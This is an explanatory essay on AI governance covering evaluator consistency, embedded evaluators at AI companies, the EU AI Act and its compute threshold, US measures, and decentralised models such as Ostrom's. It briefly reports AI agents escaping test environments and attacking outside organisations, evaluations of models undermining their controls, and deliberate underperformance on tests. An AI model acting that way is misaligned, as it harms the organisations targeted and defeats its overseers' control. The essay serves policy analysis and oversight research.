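If safety depends partly on judgement, it matters whether two competent people would reach the same conclusion. Daniel Ho, a legal scholar who also worked on Spangher and colleagues' study of preferences, tested this with food inspectors in Seattle and the surrounding county. In a randomised trial published in 2017, half the inspectors took part in about four months of peer review, in which they visited restaurants in pairs, assessed them separately and then discussed their differences. The 60 per cent rate of disagreement that Spangher and colleagues cite comes from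 these visits, where both inspectors applied the same written code.

Inspectors have many chances to disagree on a long form. If two inspectors have a 98 per cent chance of agreeing on each of 50 items, they will still differ on at least one item in about 64 per cent of visits. Even so, a restaurant's result could evidently depend on which inspector visited.

The department used the disagreements to identify parts of the code that inspectors read differently, and discussed them at weekly meetings. Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that people in both groups had carried out alone. Peer review led inspectors to record 17 to 19 per cent more violations, and results seemed to vary less between inspectors.

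Nobody knew the true number of violations, so the inspectors may have become stricter rather than more accurate. People who discuss their work can also come to share a mistake. But the trial shows that an organisation can measure inconsistency, and probably reduce it, while leaving the decision to the people on site. A formula would be more consistent, and formulas often combine facts better than experts do, but somebody would still have to inspect the kitchen to gather those facts.

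### Evaluators inside AI companies

Third-party evaluators used to test AI models mostly from outside the company, shortly before release. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that this is not enough, because many risks depend on how a company uses and controls its models internally. Apollo Research adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, which arose much earlier in development.

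METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already tried a different approach. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' unedited reasoning.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

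METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement about evidence that another team might have interpreted differently.

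OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors. The agreement limits what the team can see but allows it to explain those limits publicly. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from another evaluator, Transluce, describes a six-week visit to review the company's internal alignment tests.

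In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators the same access as an employee. The pilots also fall short of GovAI's recommendations, which include continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising serious concerns.

Evaluators who work inside a company may notice things that nobody thought to test, as the plant operators did on their rounds. They are also more likely to be captured, meaning that they come to serve the company they are supposed to check. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.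 Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Those supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks, and even they can be captured. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors deferred too much to the banks.

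Gyges is right that evaluators have little authority if the company can dismiss them. But they can give the public information it would not otherwise have. METR told readers that Anthropic had withheld most of its best evidence. An evaluator that served only the company's interests would have had little reason to mention this.

The American nuclear regulator has long stationed its own inspectors at power plants, and normally moves them within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. AI companies could similarly agree to rotate evaluators and give up the right to dismiss them. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

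Ho's method would help show how far to trust the evaluators' judgement. Two organisations could separately examine the same sample of a company's records, write down their conclusions and compare them before either spoke to the company. Agreement would not prove them right, since evaluators often belong to the same social circles. But if they disagreed as often as the food inspectors did, readers would know not to rely on a single team's verdict, and the evaluators would know which records to re-examine.

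## Does the record count against centralised AI governance?

An evaluator whom a company can dismiss has little authority, and a government could change that by law. But giving a government power over AI may look like repeating the Soviet and Tanzanian schemes. The resemblance depends on what the government centralises.

A central limit forbids a few things or imposes a few duties, and leaves people to decide the rest. Under central direction, an authority tells people in detail how to do their work. Under central ownership, one project or a few firms do the work.

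China's grain policy in 1959 was largely direction, since the government decided how much each place had to hand over. A limit would instead have barred officials from taking grain that villagers needed to eat. To set it, the government would have needed to know roughly how much a person eats, which varies fairly little, but not how much each village had grown. Villagers could have said at once if an official broke the limit.

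| | Example in AI | What the centre has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | A duty to report serious incidents | Where to draw the line, and whether somebody has crossed it |
| Direction | Detailed standards for AI that screens job applicants | How employers hire in every trade that uses such a system |
| Ownership | One project that builds all the most capable models | What users want, and what competitors would have tried |

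Even setting a limit requires some local knowledge. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is wrong for an ambulance carrying a dying patient, so the law makes an exception. As lawmakers add exceptions and conditions, a limit gradually turns into direction.

### Laws and proposals at the end of 2026

The European Union's AI Act contains both limits and direction. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. These powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, and a company can be fined just for refusing to answer the Commission's questions. Under *Article 93* (AI Act Service Desk), the Commission can ask a provider to withdraw a model, but its AI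 Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. According to a 2026 regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, the Commission can also appoint independent experts and request a model's source code.

The first test of these powers concerns AI agents that broke out of test environments in the summer. OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that Claude had attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for information, including whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU. It lacked that local knowledge, but it knew whom to ask and had the power to demand an answer. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January, though the Commission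 said only that it was assessing the replies. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers what happened during these tests.

Direction has gone less smoothly. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards for "high-risk" AI systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are unfinished. The EU has meanwhile postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of these systems and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". The delays fit the view that it is hard to write detailed instructions for many different workplaces at once, but committees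 can also be slow because their members disagree or have little reason to hurry.

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

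An order about two models is narrow, but companies can obey a limit only if they can read it. If they have to guess what will satisfy officials, the government may direct their work without written instructions. Outsiders also can't tell whether the officials had good reasons.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Even a ban on something nobody has built would need local knowledge, because officials would have to recognise a superintelligent system before anyone finished it. The bill would therefore also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, as a proxy. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, an article in Reason (2026),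 objects that the ban would cover systems people already use. In November Casar prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, and in early December Sanders again called for the wider one.

On 23 November the UN's Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The framework could contain limits, direction or neither. Earlier that month six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web, it sets no common risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed.

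### The EU's computing threshold

The EU decides which models deserve the closest attention partly by counting the floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications, used to train them. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

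A common way to estimate the number of operations used in training is to multiply the model's adjustable numbers by the number of word fragments in its training text, and then by six. In 2024 Meta released its Llama 3.1 models, trained on roughly 15 trillion word fragments. The largest had 405 billion adjustable numbers, so its training took about 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is well above the threshold. A smaller version with 70 billion adjustable numbers took about 6.3 × 10^24, which is below it.

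#### Why the EU chose it

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models of the time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, gives several reasons for using computation to identify them. Developers can estimate it before training starts, but can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. Outsiders can check it from the number of chips and how long they ran, without learning how the model works. Computation also costs money, around $7 million for 10^25 operations by the study's estimate, so the threshold mostly spares small firms.

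More computation generally produces better models. Across 231 language models, those with larger training runs tended to be better at predicting text. But Erben and colleagues add that computation does not reliably predict how well a model will do at a particular task. This matters because the danger may lie in one ability, such as helping someone make a weapon.

#### What it misses

Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computation. In December 2024 Meta released Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, and said it performed about as well as an older version with 405 billion. By the rule of thumb, the new model was below the threshold and the older one was above it. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes a similar observation about the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reached the frontier with less computation than its rivals.

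A developer can also improve a model with little extra compute after the main stage of training, or let it reason for longer when answering. The threshold does not count that reasoning, because it happens after training. It also ignores how people use the model, though a mediocre model that 200 million people consult about their health could do more harm than a far more capable one that stays in a laboratory. CERRE (2025), a research centre in Brussels, notes that the Act was originally built around AI systems in particular contexts, and that lawmakers added "unidimensional quantitative thresholds" after ChatGPT appeared. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes another study for the Commission, which suggests counting a model's users as well.

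#### How developers can respond

A developer above the threshold can openly contest the presumption. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the developer must show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk. This gives the Commission knowledge it lacks, though the developer has a reason to present that knowledge favourably.

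Developers can also dispute which operations count towards the total. Suppose one model writes 100 answers to a question and the developer keeps the best one to train another model. Counting every answer gives about 100 times as many operations for that training example as counting only the one kept. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, which explains the lawmakers' reasoning, includes generating such synthetic data in the total. Erben and colleagues would treat it as a separate process, like compiling a dataset, because developers can reuse the answers for other models.

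A dishonest developer could split a training run between several cloud companies or fail to report it. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and the Commission would need other governments' help to inspect them. Erben and colleagues suggest making developers report two estimates of the computation used, one based on the model's design and one on the chips that trained it. The two usually agree to within a factor of two. They also recommend protecting whistleblowers and investigating models that perform suspiciously well for the computation declared.

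These checks would more easily catch a developer that reported a tenth of its true total than one that was only just over the threshold. British householders who stopped at nine windows were also hard to catch, because their houses really did have nine. A leading AI company has little to gain from stopping just short of 10^25, since its best models need far more. A smaller company has more reason to do so, because it could save the cost of the extra duties by training for slightly less time.

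#### How the EU can revise it

The Commission can change the threshold without passing a new law, but it first has to decide what the threshold is for. If it wants to cover every model with a given ability, it should lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. If it wants to examine only the leading models, it should raise the threshold as training runs grow.

Erben and colleagues prefer the second aim. They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 to cover the top 10 to 20 models, and reviewing it twice a year. Their projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, so the Commission could hardly plan its staffing around the present threshold. But the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, they would grow tenfold in about eighteen months, and a threshold of 10^26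 would need raising too.

The threshold could instead be a fraction of the largest known training run, such as a tenth of its size. A leading company could then affect its competitors' duties by choosing when to disclose a new run. Test scores would measure ability more directly, but a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests, and nobody could test a model before it was trained.

France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold by July 2025, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that the Commission had made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year. But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed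 to a change, although the threshold reflected technology from two and a half years earlier. The official text of late July still set the threshold at 10^25.

China's grain planners also worked from figures that were more than two years old, but the Commission can correct its mistakes more easily than they could. It can designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a scientific panel warns it. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue for an exemption. The lawmakers also described computation as only one approximation of ability, so they did not treat what they left unmeasured as negligible. The Commission could still make that mistake by failing to use its other powers.

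Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that regulators should use training compute to decide which models to examine but not, on its own, which safeguards to require. Airports similarly use metal detectors to decide whom to search, not whom to arrest. A crude proxy is acceptable for choosing which models to examine because the examination will usually reveal a false alarm. It works less well for dangerous models that use too little compute to trigger an examination.

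### The argument from local knowledge

The case against central control of AI starts from Hayek's argument that useful knowledge is spread among many people. It can be put in five steps:

1. The knowledge needed to govern AI well is spread among its users, its developers and the people it affects.
2. Much of this knowledge reaches a central office late, distorted or not at all.
3. A central rule replaces decisions that these people would have made using what they know.
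4. A central mistake affects everyone, and leaves nobody under a different rule to compare with.
5. AI governance will therefore go better if many people and institutions decide for themselves.

The first step is hard to deny, because a hospital's staff know how its patients respond to a chatbot and the developer knows how it trained the model.

The second step is true of only some knowledge. A regulator can demand a developer's records, but not the feel for a model that researchers get from working with it every day. The Commission could request information fairly easily after the summer's incidents because it was asking about particular events.

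How much the third step matters depends on the form of control. A ban on AI systems that design nerve agents replaces very few decisions that anyone should want to make. Detailed standards for hiring software replace thousands of decisions by employers who know their trade. A single owner replaces the decisions of every company that might have built something different.

The fourth step doesn't depend on tacit knowledge. Researchers could judge England's hospital targets largely because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings. If every country had adopted the ratings in the same year, falling waiting times would have been much harder to interpret. A worldwide rule for AI would create the same problem even if it were well designed, though researchers could still compare the years before and after it.

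The case against centralised governance also assumes that people with local knowledge have good reason to use it well. Hayek's shipper loses his own money if he fills a steamer badly. A developer that releases a dangerous model may know more about it than any regulator, but other people will bear most of the harm. The argument from knowledge therefore counts heavily against central ownership, somewhat less against central direction, and only a little against a few clear limits.

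### When local decisions are not enough

A model trained abroad can still harm a country with careful rules, just as OpenAI's test involved Hugging Face without giving it a chance to refuse.

Governments have used central limits to deal with such harms before. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to phase out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, such as those in refrigerators and spray cans. They set dates and quantities and left engineers to find substitutes. They also allowed exceptions, notably for asthma inhalers that had no substitute yet. The agreement worked very well, but it had advantages that AI governance lacks. Relatively few companies made the chemicals, a factory's output is much easier to measure than a model's danger, and chemicals can't be copied and sent over the Internet as models can.

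Races between firms are a different problem. Suppose two AI companies can each test a new model for six more months or release it now. If both wait, each earns 10. If both release, each earns 7. If only one waits, it earns 4 and its rival earns 13. Each company does better by releasing now, whatever the other does, so both release and earn 7 instead of 10. A rule that makes both wait would help, but more local knowledge would not, because both companies already know everything relevant.

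In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a related request for outside evaluators and an exemption from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). Constantin remarked that Europe had already written much of this into law. A public rule also has an advantage over a private agreement, since companies allowed to agree on longer testing may be tempted to agree on prices or on keeping out newcomers.

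The hardest problem for decentralisation is danger on a scale that rules out trial and error. Letting ten regions try different policies is sensible when a failure stays in one region. But suppose ten developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe that affects everyone. The chance that at least one does so in a year is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 per cent. Having many independent developers increases this danger, and although their variety would help people learn from smaller mistakes, an irreversible catastrophe would leave no chance to apply what was learned from it.

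However, a ruler can abuse this reply by citing a danger that is too great to test, since almost any power may seem justified when nobody can check the claim by experiment. Scott noted that war and economic collapse often brought to power the rulers who carried out the worst schemes. The reply is safest when it supports a narrow limit that expires unless lawmakers renew it, and when outsiders can examine the evidence. It gives much less support to central direction, because a government can stop a race or forbid a dangerous experiment without telling hospitals how to use a chatbot.

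### Preventing harm and defining a good life

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want developers to build AI that helps people flourish as well as avoiding harm. They describe avoiding harm as "easier, measurable, and justifiable regardless of the values at stake". Because flourishing varies with culture, circumstances and stage of life, they want people and communities to choose what a system should help them with, and many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one.

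If they are right, more central control is acceptable over AI safety than over what counts as a good life. Almost everyone wants to stop AI from helping to make nerve gas, so a single rule overrides few reasonable views. But suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to give up a job abroad and look after her father. Some families would see this as an obvious duty and others as a waste of her education. A company that trains the chatbot to favour one answer is deciding a question it has no special knowledge of, possibly for millions of people.

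The researchers do not conclude that a system should do whatever users ask. They distinguish between a person who asks for help keeping to her own long-term goals and a company that sets those goals for her. This distinction is sensible, but a user who accepts a default without reading it falls somewhere in between.

The line between safety and flourishing is also less clear for milder harms. A nurse may ask what dose of a drug is fatal so that she can avoid it, but someone considering suicide may ask the same question. People disagree about how much risk a chatbot should take in answering. So the case for central control is stronger for catastrophic harms than for the milder ones that companies also call safety issues.

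### Ways to divide control

#### Polycentric governance

Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how communities manage resources such as pastures, fisheries and irrigation water. She found communities that had looked after a shared resource for centuries, although many economists had assumed that people would ruin one unless the state controlled it or somebody owned it.

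*Governing the Commons* (1990) describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Neighbours could see how much hay a family had, so they could enforce the rule without surveying the whole mountain.

She drew eight principles from many such cases, and *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* applies them to AI. Under these principles, the resource and its users have clear boundaries. The rules suit local conditions, most people affected can help to change them, and those who monitor compliance answer to the users. Punishments start small, and disputes are inexpensive to settle. Outside authorities respect the community's right to organise, and larger systems are governed in several layers. Ostrom used the term "polycentric" for an arrangement with many overlapping centres of authority.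 For AI, a national regulator might require hospitals to report serious incidents, a group of hospitals might pool the reports, and each hospital might decide which systems to use.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that people may use a shared resource without contributing to it, and that only a few firms and states have enough computing power to train leading models. Some companies also call a model open while withholding much of what others need to study or rebuild it. AI companies can't see one another's training runs the way Törbel's villagers could watch one another's barns. A pasture also usually deteriorates slowly enough for people to notice. Polycentric governance therefore seems better suited to deciding how hospitals use AI than to stopping one developer from taking a catastrophic risk.

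#### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, the legal scholar who co-wrote the work on incomplete contracts, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed another arrangement in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one. The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed.

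This leaves most direction to people who work closely with AI companies and can change their methods quickly. But the government still has to measure the results, which is harder for a low chance of catastrophe than for car accidents, because there is nothing to count until it is too late. Companies may also prefer a lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Hadfield and Clark rely on government oversight to prevent this, so officials would need enough expertise to tell an efficient regulator from a lax one.

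#### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should focus on making society more resilient to AI's harms. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They oppose policies that keep powerful models in a few hands, partly because a single failure or leak would then do more damage.

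In their approach, many defenders act where they can see the problem. A developer may not be able to tell whether an innocent-looking email its model writes is part of a fraud, but an email provider that sees thousands of copies going to strangers has a better chance. The approach uses local knowledge well, and its defences would also help against criminals who don't use AI.

Resilience works best when the first attack does limited damage and defenders have time to respond. It would be a poor main defence against an engineered virus that spread faster than anyone could make a vaccine, though better hospitals and surveillance would still save lives. The case for resilience also depends partly on Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of gradual change. That forecast is mainly about how fast organisations will change, so it is compatible with the fact that more than a billion people already use AI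 systems every month. If AI began to act on its own much faster than institutions could adapt, governments would have more reason to limit what developers build.

### When companies do the centralising

Weakening a regulator does not necessarily give users more power, and may leave the same decisions with a few companies. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, AI could make large firms even larger. A company that serves hundreds of millions of people and judges its success by how often they return may know as little about their lives as a ministry that counted grain deliveries.

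In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) worries about systems that steer users' choices. Employers enrol staff in a pension by default, which leaves them free to opt out but makes most of them more likely to stay. An AI assistant could frame thousands of decisions for each user in this way. Koralus thinks this could prevent people from learning by making different choices and comparing the results. But he also cites an analysis that found no remaining evidence that such "nudges" work after correcting for the tendency to publish positive results, which gives some reason to doubt the concern. An assistant that adapts to each user might be more persuasive than a default pension enrolment, but that needs separate evidence.

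Competition helps only if the competitors make different mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found that models from different companies tended to fail on the same questions, so a user who switches may get the same errors. An employee whose boss chose the software, or a loan applicant whose bank used a model to reject them, usually can't switch.

One publicly owned project could end the race between companies, and it might be more willing to publish its safety research. But it would remove the rival products and independent developers that show what a single organisation has missed. If the same government owned and regulated the project, officials would have a reason to excuse its failures, like the Soviet party officials who helped managers falsify their reports. A public monopoly, like a private one, would need evaluators it could not dismiss and some way for outsiders to build and test alternatives.
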